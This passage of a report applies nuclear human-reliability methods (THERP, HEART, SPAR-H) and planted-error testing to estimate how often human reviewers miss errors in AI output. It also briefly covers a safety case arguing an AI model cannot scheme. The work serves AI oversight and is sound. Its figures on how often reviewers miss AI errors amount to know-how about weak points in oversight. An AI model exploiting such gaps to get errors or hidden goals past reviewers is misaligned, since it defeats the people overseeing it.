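| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows that when dependence is high, a second checker who would miss only 1 error in 1,000 working alone still misses half of the errors the first checker missed. Making the two checks less alike reduces that share a great deal, while making the second checker more skilful hardly changes it.

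In SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, the analyst chooses the level of dependence by asking whether the crew is the same, whether the two actions are close together in time, whether they are in the same place, and whether the second person gets any new cues. A second attempt by the same crew, soon afterwards and in the same place, is completely dependent on the first, so it gets no credit. A different crew has moderate dependence if it acts soon afterwards and usually low dependence if it acts later.

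SPAR-H also limits the benefit of long chains of checkers. If the third person in a sequence fails, dependence must be at least moderate, and for the fourth it must be at least high. Suppose four people check the same item and each has a 0.1 chance of missing an error. If their misses were unrelated, all four would miss it 1 time in 10,000. With low, moderate and high dependence for the second, third and fourth person, the probability is

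$$0.1 \times 0.145 \times 0.229 \times 0.55 \approx 0.0018,$$

which is 18 times higher. THERP is stricter still, and gives no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task.

None of the four questions is about whether the checkers find the same errors difficult. Two reviewers working in different cities, a day apart, would usually be rated as having low dependence, even if neither knows enough about encryption to spot a flaw in it. For reviewers of AI output, finding the same errors difficult probably matters more than sitting in the same room.

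### A HEART calculation

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985 and applies to any industry. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe its structure. It has nine generic types of task, each with a base probability of failure, and 38 *error-producing conditions*, each with the largest multiplier it could justify. The analyst also judges how strongly each condition applies. With B for the base probability, M for a condition's maximum multiplier and A for the share of its full effect that is present (from 0 to 1), the calculation is

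$$\text{human error probability} = B \times \prod_i \left[(M_i - 1)A_i + 1\right].$$

Imagine an engineer who has to check a colleague's calculations for a pressure vessel near the end of a shift. HEART's base value for a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill is 0.16. Shortage of time has a maximum multiplier of 11. If the analyst judges that a tenth of the full effect is present, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2. Boredom has a maximum of 1.4, and half of its effect gives a factor of 1.2. The human error probability is then

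$$0.16 \times 2 \times 1.2 = 0.384.$$

The result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Another analyst who put the time pressure at three-tenths instead of one-tenth would get 0.77. With the full effect of time pressure, the product exceeds 1, so the analyst has to cap it at 1.

Several of HEART's conditions could apply to someone who checks other people's work:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier |
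|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with a situation that is potentially important but occurs infrequently or is new | 17 |
| Shortage of time to detect and correct errors | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Little or no independent checking or testing of output | 3 |
| Boredom | 1.4 |
| Prolonged inactivity or highly repetitive work with a low mental workload | 1.1 for the first half hour, then 1.05 for each further hour |

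Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers to check whether the multipliers were still accurate. Only 180 met their criteria, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable error counts. They revised six multipliers, added two conditions (distraction and time of day), and kept the other 32 multipliers unchanged. New evidence supported some of those 32, but others had only a lack of contrary evidence, which is much weaker support. Williams also invented HEART, so the review is not an independent test of it.

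Individual multipliers can rest on very little evidence. HEART treats surplus team members as a condition that makes errors more likely, and Bell and Williams raised its multiplier from 1.03 to 1.2 per extra person. The only new study they found on this condition was of driving tests, which candidates failed 1.29 times as often when another candidate was present.

### Is there a multiplier for rare targets?

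The multiplier of 17 describes the problem of a control-room operator who faces an accident that has never happened at the plant and may not know what the readings mean or what to do. Rare targets pose a different problem, though the multiplier sounds as if it covers them. An airport screener who misses a gun knows what guns look like but hardly ever finds one.

The multiplier of 17 is also much too large. When targets were rare, miss rates rose by a factor of 2.5 among radiologists looking for cancer and by a factor of about four in the first laboratory searches for tools. Radiologists missed 12% of cancers when cancer was common, and multiplying that rate by 17 would give an impossible probability of about 2. The multiplier makes more sense for a kind of AI error that nobody has seen before, because the reviewer is unfamiliar with what has gone wrong. Even then, it would represent unfamiliarity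 and not the reviewer's low expectation of finding an error.

No single multiplier could represent rarity well, because its effect on misses depends on how hard the targets are to recognise. Suppose rarity raises the criterion from 0 to 1 for three people with different sensitivity (d′):

| d′ | Miss rate at c = 0 | Miss rate at c = 1 | Miss rate multiplied by | Odds of a miss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
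| 1 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 40.1% | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 8.1 |

The same change in the criterion doubles the miss rate for hard targets and multiplies it by seven for easy ones. A factor applied to the odds of a miss varies less between hard and easy targets, and it can't push the probability above 1.

HEART's closest equivalent to the vigilance decrement is its multiplier for prolonged, repetitive work, which reaches about 1.21 after two and a half hours. In Mackworth's clock test, detection fell by a tenth in the first half hour. For someone who starts by detecting 90% of targets, that drop would nearly double misses, from 10% to 19%. HEART's multiplier for the same half hour would raise them only to 11%. The multiplier is closer to the results from English breast screening, where the central estimate was an 8% rise in the odds of a miss over 200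 cases.

It also comes close to the figures for Anthropic's testers, but the multiplier is misleading there. Their misses rose from about 83% to about 95%, a factor of only 1.14, although they were catching less than a third as many dangerous commands as before. When people already miss most targets, the miss rate has little room to rise, so the multiplier can be small even when the check has lost nearly all its protective value.

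The multiplier of 3 for little or no independent checking applies to the person who does the work, not to the checker. On a simple reading, if errors are three times as common without a check, the checker misses about 33% of them. That is three times THERP's value for a routine check with a written list and close to the radiologists' miss rate in the clinic. The agreement with the radiologists may well be a coincidence, but the gap between the two methods is harder to dismiss because both are supposed to describe industrial work.

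### Detection in later methods

SPAR-H starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a situation and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight influences: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Degraded fitness, which could include fatigue, multiplies the probability by 5. None of the eight influences covers how often the thing to be detected occurs.

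For a highly complex diagnosis (× 5) by a very experienced person (× 0.5), with everything else normal, SPAR-H gives an error probability of 0.025. The radiologists in the clinic missed cancers at twelve times that rate. SPAR-H is meant for operators who have alarms, procedures and instruments to show them that something is wrong, so the gap isn't really a fault in the method. But an estimate could be much too low if someone applied the base value to people who have to find the problem themselves.

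SPAR-H has one feature that would suit the low-prevalence effect. When three or more influences are unfavourable, the analyst multiplies all the factors together to get S and then calculates, from the base probability B,

$$\text{human error probability} = \frac{B \times S}{B(S-1)+1}.$$

This is the same as multiplying the odds of failure by S, so the resulting probability of failure always stays below 1. A factor for rare targets could work the same way if somebody estimated one from the experiments.

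The cause-based decision tree, another method nuclear analysts use, has a branch for failures of attention. The analyst considers whether workload is high, whether the operator has to check once or keep monitoring, where the display is, and whether it has an alarm. The probabilities run from negligible to 0.03, with the highest for a busy operator who has to monitor a back-panel display that has no alarm. Sustained monitoring counts as harder than a single check, but even the highest probability is well below the miss rates of people searching for rare targets.

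NARA, a British successor to HEART for nuclear plants, also combines generic tasks with multipliers, so it has the same problem that one multiplier can't fit both easy and hard targets.

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) has the most detailed treatment of detection. It divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The analyst estimates the probability of each relevant kind of failure, adds these probabilities together, and separately calculates the probability of running out of time. The distinction between detection and understanding resembles Drury's division of inspection into search and decision. A reviewer who never reads the faulty line of code has failed at detection, while one who reads it and thinks it is correct has failed at understanding.

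IDHEAS-ECA has 20 influences on performance, including mental fatigue, distraction, task complexity and familiarity with the scenario. The fatigue influence lets the method account for the vigilance decrement, at least when people get tired. The method has no separate influence for how rarely a signal occurs. Adding one should be possible, because the NRC already collects human error data from published experiments, as well as from plant records, simulator studies and expert judgement.

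### What the British regulator expects

ONR's guide describes what nuclear inspectors should look for when a company claims that people will act reliably, but it does not prescribe a method. Several of its points would apply directly to reviewers of AI output.

A company that takes a probability from a database has to show that the people in the data worked in sufficiently similar conditions. It also has to state the limitations of its sources, and a second analyst should be able to reach a similar result. ONR also warns against basing a probability on operating experience alone, because people underreport failures. This problem is worse in AI review because reviewers can't report misses they don't notice.

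ONR's guide warns inspectors about companies that choose a deliberately pessimistic probability to avoid detailed analysis, because a cautious number doesn't show that the person can do the task at all. It also warns them about companies that skip the analysis because an action will rarely be needed. In ONR's view, a rarely needed action will be unfamiliar, so it requires more analysis. This is the closest the guide comes to the low-prevalence effect, but it concerns unfamiliarity, as does HEART's multiplier of 17.

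The guide does cover something close to automation complacency. Analysts should look for cases where people might rely too much on automated protection and fail to do their own part. They should also consider *violations*, which are deliberate but not malicious departures from a rule. A programmer commits a violation by approving an agent's commands without reading them when the rules require reading. A miss rate from an experiment in which everyone tried to find the errors would not include errors missed this way.

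ONR sets no absolute minimum for a human error probability. But if a company claims less than 1 in 100,000, for one person's action or for several combined, inspectors may want evidence that it has examined the conditions and the dependence across the whole sequence. They may also ask whether engineered protection would be better than relying on people. Simply multiplying the miss probabilities of two checks, at 0.003 each, would give a figure below that level.

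A company also has to apply a *human performance limiting value*, a minimum for the combined error probability of all the human actions in a sequence. It allows for influences that everyone shares, such as a heavy workload or a poor safety culture, and for errors that nobody predicted, which become the main risk once the calculated probability is very small. The company still has to analyse direct dependence between the actions before applying this minimum. SPAR-H's procedure ends with a similar limit, which the NRC calls a "minimum value cutoff".

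ONR considers evidence best when it comes from conditions as close as practicable to the real work. Walking through a task at the plant gives more confidence than talking it through around a table, and a new and hazardous task may need trials in a highly realistic simulation. If people have to perform over long periods, the company should show that they can. If it claims that extra time makes them more reliable, it should explain what will happen in that time to reveal the error, such as a new alarm or a change of shift. Such an explanation would be hard to give for a reviewer who has unlimited time and no alarm.

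### Should anyone use these tables for AI reviewers?

The strongest reason to use the tables is that people who leave them out often assume something less defensible, such as that a reviewer catches every error or that two reviewers' misses are unrelated. THERP's range of 0.02 to 0.5 for a routine written check includes the miss rates of radiologists and of inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. Anyone who claims that an AI reviewer misses 1 error in 1,000 would have to explain why the reviewer does so much better than a technician checking valves against a list. Bell and Williams also cite validation studies that found HEART's estimates broadly in line with known data and its insights equivalent to those of more complicated methods.

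The methods also require analysts to describe the task, which is useful regardless of the number they produce. An analyst who has to write down what the reviewer sees, how long they have and what would alert them to an error may discover that nothing would alert them.

The case against borrowing THERP's numbers is stronger, mainly because they measure a different kind of failure. A technician with a list knows that valve 12 should be open and can see that it is closed. An AI reviewer often has neither a list of correct answers nor a visible sign that an answer is wrong. Programmers missed 61% of the silent defects in an AI agent's code, which is above the top of THERP's range, and Anthropic's testers missed even more. THERP's category for checking without written materials has a range wide enough to include both results, but that range, 0.04 to 1, is almost useless for predicting how a particular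 reviewer will perform.

The numbers are uncertain even in the nuclear industry, where they come from. In 2004, a working group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency called the scarcity of data on human performance a significant challenge (NEA, 2015). The NRC has found that different methods make different assumptions and often produce different results. ONR, which has published research on people who work with computers, notes that companies typically base their claims about such work on methods older than computer interfaces. Methods that old can't include data on people who approve an AI agent's work.

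AI systems also change much faster than valves do. An update can change the kinds of error a system makes without changing the reviewer's screen or instructions. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* recommends monitoring a safety case's assumptions about people for as long as the system is in use, and revising the case when the evidence changes. A company that took 0.1 from the 1983 table would therefore have to argue after each major update that its reviewers' task still resembled the one in the table.

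## What miss probability a safety argument can credit

Suppose a company's AI system is wrong in 1 of 1,000 outputs, and a person checks every output before release. The company's safety argument credits this reviewer with missing only 1 error in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 released error in 100,000 outputs:

$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001.$$

If the reviewer really misses 3 errors in 10, the company releases 1 error in about 3,300 outputs, which is thirty times the rate it claims. Over a million outputs, it would release 300 errors instead of the claimed 10, compared with 1,000 if there were no reviewer.

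### From 0.01 to 0.3

To miss only 1% of errors without flagging many correct outputs, a reviewer has to be extremely good at telling the two apart. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use the standard formula for d′ to calculate the sensitivity a detection target requires. A 1% miss rate with a 5% false alarm rate requires a d′ of about 4.0. The radiologists who read mammograms in the clinic had a d′ of roughly 1.4. A reviewer with that d′ would have to flag about 82% of correct outputs to miss only 1% of errors. Even with a d′ of 2.5, the reviewer would have to flag 43% of them.

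Miss rates in several other studies are close to 0.3. The radiologists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, cytologists in Boston missed 30% of abnormal cells when these were rare, and volunteers missed about 30% of tools at a prevalence of 1% or 2%. Caruso and colleagues describe miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when experimenters change only prevalence.

The 0.3 figure applies to AI review only by analogy, though. Participants in those studies searched images for known kinds of target, mostly at a prevalence of 1% or more. A reviewer of AI output looks for errors of unknown form at perhaps a tenth of that prevalence, although often with more time and better tools. The agreement around 0.3 is also partly a coincidence, because each miss rate depends on how difficult the targets were.

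People who checked AI output did worse, even when errors were common. They missed 56% of planted scoring errors, 61% of silent defects in code, and 86% of dangerous commands. So a miss probability of 0.3 isn't a cautious upper limit. It is useful for showing how much a safety argument depends on the reviewer, but a company has to measure its reviewers' miss rate before claiming 0.3.

### When the AI improves

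Suppose the same AI system used to be wrong in 1 of 50 outputs, and the reviewer missed 30% of those errors. After developers reduce the error rate to 1 in 1,000, the reviewer gets used to correct output and misses 50%. (Both miss rates are illustrative.)

| Per 1,000 outputs | Earlier AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 20 | 1 |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 30% | 50% |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 14 | 0.5 |
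| Errors released | 6 | 0.5 |

Released errors fall by a factor of 12, so the better AI is well worth having. But a company that assumed a constant miss rate of 30% would expect 0.3 released errors per 1,000 outputs, when the true figure is 0.5. The reviewer also prevents only 0.5 errors per 1,000 outputs, down from 14.

If a reviewer becomes less careful as the AI improves, a miss rate of 30% can rise by a factor of at most 3.3, because it can't exceed 100%. If the AI's error rate falls by more than that factor, fewer errors are released even if the reviewer stops checking altogether. A smaller improvement might not reduce released errors. If the error rate fell only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 and the reviewer stopped checking, released errors would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 per 1,000 outputs.

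The number of released errors also depends on how many outputs the company produces. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-generated material than they can review, multiplies the release rate by volume. If the improved AI in the table leads the company to produce 20,000 outputs, up from 1,000, released errors rise from 6 to 10. Reviewers may also get less time for each output. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion gives patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

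The company's records would exaggerate the improvement, because they contain only the errors that reviewers catch. In the table, caught errors fall by a factor of 28, while released errors fall by a factor of 12. The same problem can affect the estimate of the AI's error rate. If the company estimated 1 in 1,000 by counting the errors its reviewers caught, and reviewers miss 30% of errors, the AI is wrong in about 1.4 of 1,000 outputs. The company then releases 1 error in about 2,300 outputs instead of 1 in 3,300.

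Keeping the miss rate constant would take money. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. For example, suppose a reviewer needs five minutes per output, catches 70% of errors and earns only a bonus for each catch. To cover the reviewer's time, the bonus has to equal about 6 hours' pay at 1 error in 50 and about 119 hours' pay at 1 error in 1,000. If the company paid by the hour instead, the reviewer would earn just as much for approving everything unread.

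### Adding a second reviewer

The company could add a second reviewer who also misses 30% of errors when working alone, and let either person stop a release. The table applies the nuclear handbook's dependence formulas to this pair, with the AI still wrong in 1 of 1,000 outputs.

| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate on errors the first missed | Both miss | Release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 9% | 1 in 11,000 |
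| Moderate | 40% | 12% | 1 in 8,300 |
| High | 65% | 19.5% | 1 in 5,100 |
| Complete | 100% | 30% | 1 in 3,300 |

Even if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the company releases nine times as many errors as it claims. It would need four such reviewers to bring the combined miss rate below 1%, or nine if each additional reviewer missed 65% of the errors that got past everyone before them.

The other checker could be an AI system. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same hazard 6% of the time. The paper argues that people and AI systems fail in entirely different ways, but the two detection rates don't establish this. With those rates, both could miss the same hazard anywhere from 0% of the time, if their misses never coincide, to 20%,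 if the AI misses everything the person misses. As Gan and Gan point out, a person and an AI model could both rely on the same incorrect reference material. A company can measure the overlap by giving both checkers the same planted errors and counting how many get past both.

### How many planted errors a claim needs

If a reviewer has a probability m of missing each error, the chance that they catch all of n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. A test with no misses supports a miss rate below m, at 95% confidence, when

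$$(1-m)^n \le 0.05.$$

The table gives the smallest number of errors that satisfies this condition, the number needed if the reviewer misses one, and how many outputs would contain enough errors at the AI's natural rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Claim | Errors needed, no misses | Errors needed, one miss | Outputs needed at the natural rate, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 30% | 9 | 14 | about 9,000 |
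| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | about 29,000 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | about 299,000 |

At five minutes per output, reviewing 299,000 outputs would take about 25,000 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work. Even a reviewer who misses only 0.5% of errors, half the claimed rate, would have just a 22% chance of passing the test by catching all 299.

Putting the 299 errors into 3,000 outputs would make the test practical, but about 10% of those outputs would be wrong, roughly a hundred times the natural rate. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the test would probably understate the miss rate in ordinary work.

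Spreading the test over many reviewers helps. If 100 reviewers each see three planted errors among 3,000 outputs, the company gets 300 results while only doubling the natural prevalence. Anthropic similarly tested 1,053 testers with one dangerous command each, and the standard 95% interval for their miss rate is narrow, from about 84% to 88%. But such a test measures the group's average, so it can hide a few reviewers who miss nearly everything.

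Alternatively, the company could permanently plant enough errors to keep 10% of outputs wrong, so that reviewers always work under test conditions. It could then credit the measured miss rate while it kept planting errors, but only for the kinds of error it plants. Gan and Gan stress that limit and recommend planting the kinds of error that the safety claim covers. They also recommend recording false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

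Gan and Gan calculate how precisely such a test measures sensitivity. For people who catch half the errors at a 5% false alarm rate, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Increasing the correct outputs to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. The smaller test can distinguish these people from a group that catches 90% of errors, but it can't detect a gradual loss of skill.

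Skill can decline when AI does most of the checking. Gan and Gan describe a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before their centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in doctors' effort could explain some of the drop. Still, a miss rate measured last year may no longer be correct.

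AI companies could adapt a rule from the nuclear industry. US reactor operators have to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to stay active. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. Gan and Gan suggest a similar arrangement for reviewers, with a minimum amount of checking without AI help, regular tests, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum.

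A test should count an error as caught only if the reviewer's response stops it, because a flagged error can still go uncorrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 31% of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, something had flagged a problem but no response had removed it. The sample excludes successful runs, in which a response may have worked, and an AI model annotated the runs.

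Companies can also learn something without planting errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often reviewers override an AI system with its measured error rate. Since reviewers can't stop more errors than the number of outputs they override,

$$\text{miss rate} \ge 1 - \frac{\text{override rate}}{\text{AI error rate}}.$$

If the AI is wrong in 10 of 10,000 outputs and the reviewer overrides 4, the reviewer misses at least 60% of the errors. A high override rate is much less informative, because every override could be a false alarm.

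### Separate values for different kinds of error

Some kinds of error are much easier to miss than others, and a single miss probability for all errors hides this difference. An automatic test may already have flagged some errors, and the reviewer may be able to see others by reading the output. The reviewer can find the rest only through independent work, such as looking up a source or writing a new test. The table divides the 100 errors expected in 100,000 outputs among these kinds. The shares and miss probabilities are illustrative.

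| Kind of error | Errors | Miss probability | Released errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a failed test | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Visible on reading | 30 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Visible only after independent work | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 0.32 on average | 32 |

The coding-agent experiment supports a low miss probability for errors that a test flags. Dissanayake and colleagues report that programmers readily identified defects when a check visibly failed. But the programmers also had to pass the check before moving on. That requirement explains much of the result, so a reviewer who is free to dismiss a failed test provides less protection.

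Other estimates for flagged errors are assumptions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food-assistance payments in the United States, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tests 60% and 100%. With AI and ordinary review combined, 24 jurisdictions reach their target at 60% and 27 at 100%, so the count depends only weakly on the assumption. By contrast, the release rate in the company's safety argument is directly proportional to the miss probability.

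A miss probability of 0.3 is most plausible for errors that reviewers can see by reading the output, because these are the closest match to tumours in mammograms. The size of the error still matters, as it did in Dong and colleagues' study, where experts checked an AI judge's scores.

The value of 0.9 for errors that require independent work comes from the hardest task in the coding experiment. The agent's program merged back-to-back classes it should have kept separate. Programmers could find the defect by testing two back-to-back classes, or by noticing a "<=" in the code that should have been "<". Eleven of 12 failed to fix it. With so few people, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 62% to nearly 100%.

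For errors like this one, the miss rate depends heavily on whether reviewers do the extra work of producing evidence that could reveal the error. Across all six tasks, programmers produced such evidence for the silent defect in 35 of 71 cases and fixed the defect in 26 of those 35. If a company could make every reviewer produce such evidence, and they used it equally well, the miss rate would fall from 61% to about 26%. The 26% figure is probably optimistic, because better programmers were more likely to run the right tests.

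Independent work is harder on long tasks. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, so someone who sees only the final output may have to reconstruct most of the run to find it.

Using a separate miss probability for each kind of error shows where better review would help. In the table, catching every error that a test flags would prevent five of the 32 released errors. Reducing the miss probability for the hardest kind from 0.9 to 0.26 would prevent about 13, but the company would still release about 19 errors in 100,000 outputs when it claims to release one. If an update changes the mix of errors but not the miss probability for each kind, the company can recalculate the total.

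### What safety cases and standards ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes one for an AI system that helps evaluate tenders. The combined AI and human process had an inconsistency rate of 2.8%, below a preset limit of 5%, at 95% confidence.

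However, inconsistency can be low even when the miss rate is high. A reviewer who approves everything an AI recommends never disagrees with it and misses every error it makes. Low inconsistency shows that adding the AI hasn't made decisions more variable, but it doesn't show that anyone would notice a wrong decision.

An outside review found a more basic problem in a Google DeepMind safety case, which argues that an AI model is unable to scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the case relies on human oversight without adequately specifying how that oversight would operate. A human reviewer's miss probability cannot be measured until the reviewer's task is defined. The review also rejects the analogy between AI systems and human employees, partly because AI systems can produce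 more than people can realistically review and are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. It sets no maximum miss rate and prescribes no test of whether reviewers catch errors. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers the double check disproportionate.

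Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether staff have had training and whether the system has a stop button. An empirical test would have people oversee the system for a set period and record whether they detect wrong outputs and correctly override them. Only the empirical test can produce a miss rate, so a safety argument that depends on a particular miss probability can't rely on a checklist alone. But the test is expensive, its results may not transfer to other settings, and organisations may have to repeat it after updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the answers are unclear.

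*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight from DIN, Germany's standards body, has clauses on testing for automation bias, limits on residual risk and the independence of people who check biometric matches. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and set the public enquiry to end on 7 October. In the final clause on testing, a requirement to count missed errors would be far more useful than a requirement to show that staff know what automation bias is.

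DIN's *Information technology* (2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 42105, international guidance on human oversight. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) for use until the European standards are ready.

### Credit without a measurement

Most companies have not measured how often their reviewers miss errors. One position is that a safety argument should give untested reviewers little or no credit. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in charge but has no practical ability to exercise independent judgement. A company can't tell such a reviewer from a careful one by their approval rates. Withholding credit until reviewers are tested also encourages companies to test them.

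The other position is that a modest default is more accurate, because people do catch conspicuous errors. Even Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. In its experiment, three experts assessed 280 research runs without knowing how each output had been produced. A run counted as a failure if the approved output had a critical defect, but as a success if the lead researcher had refused to publish because of a flaw.

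That experiment measures the right outcome, whether bad work gets released. But its lead researchers had the authority to stop a project, so it isn't good evidence about someone who approves an agent's actions while doing other work. It also counts justified refusals as successes, which doesn't show how much good work a cautious researcher would reject.

The two positions are closer to each other than to the company's claim. The release rate is 1 in 1,000 with no credit and 1 in 2,000 with a default miss probability of 0.5, while the company claims 1 in 100,000.

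Setting a different default for each kind of error removes much of the remaining disagreement. A miss probability of 0.1 is reasonable for errors that fail a test when reviewers can't release the output until it passes. For errors that are visible on reading, 0.5 is defensible if review is the person's main task and they have time to read. Errors that require independent work have no good basis for any default credit, because many reviewers never do that work. With the mix of errors in the earlier table, these values give 40 released errors in 100,000 outputs, or 1 in 2,500. The company would need test results from its own reviewers to claim a lower rate.
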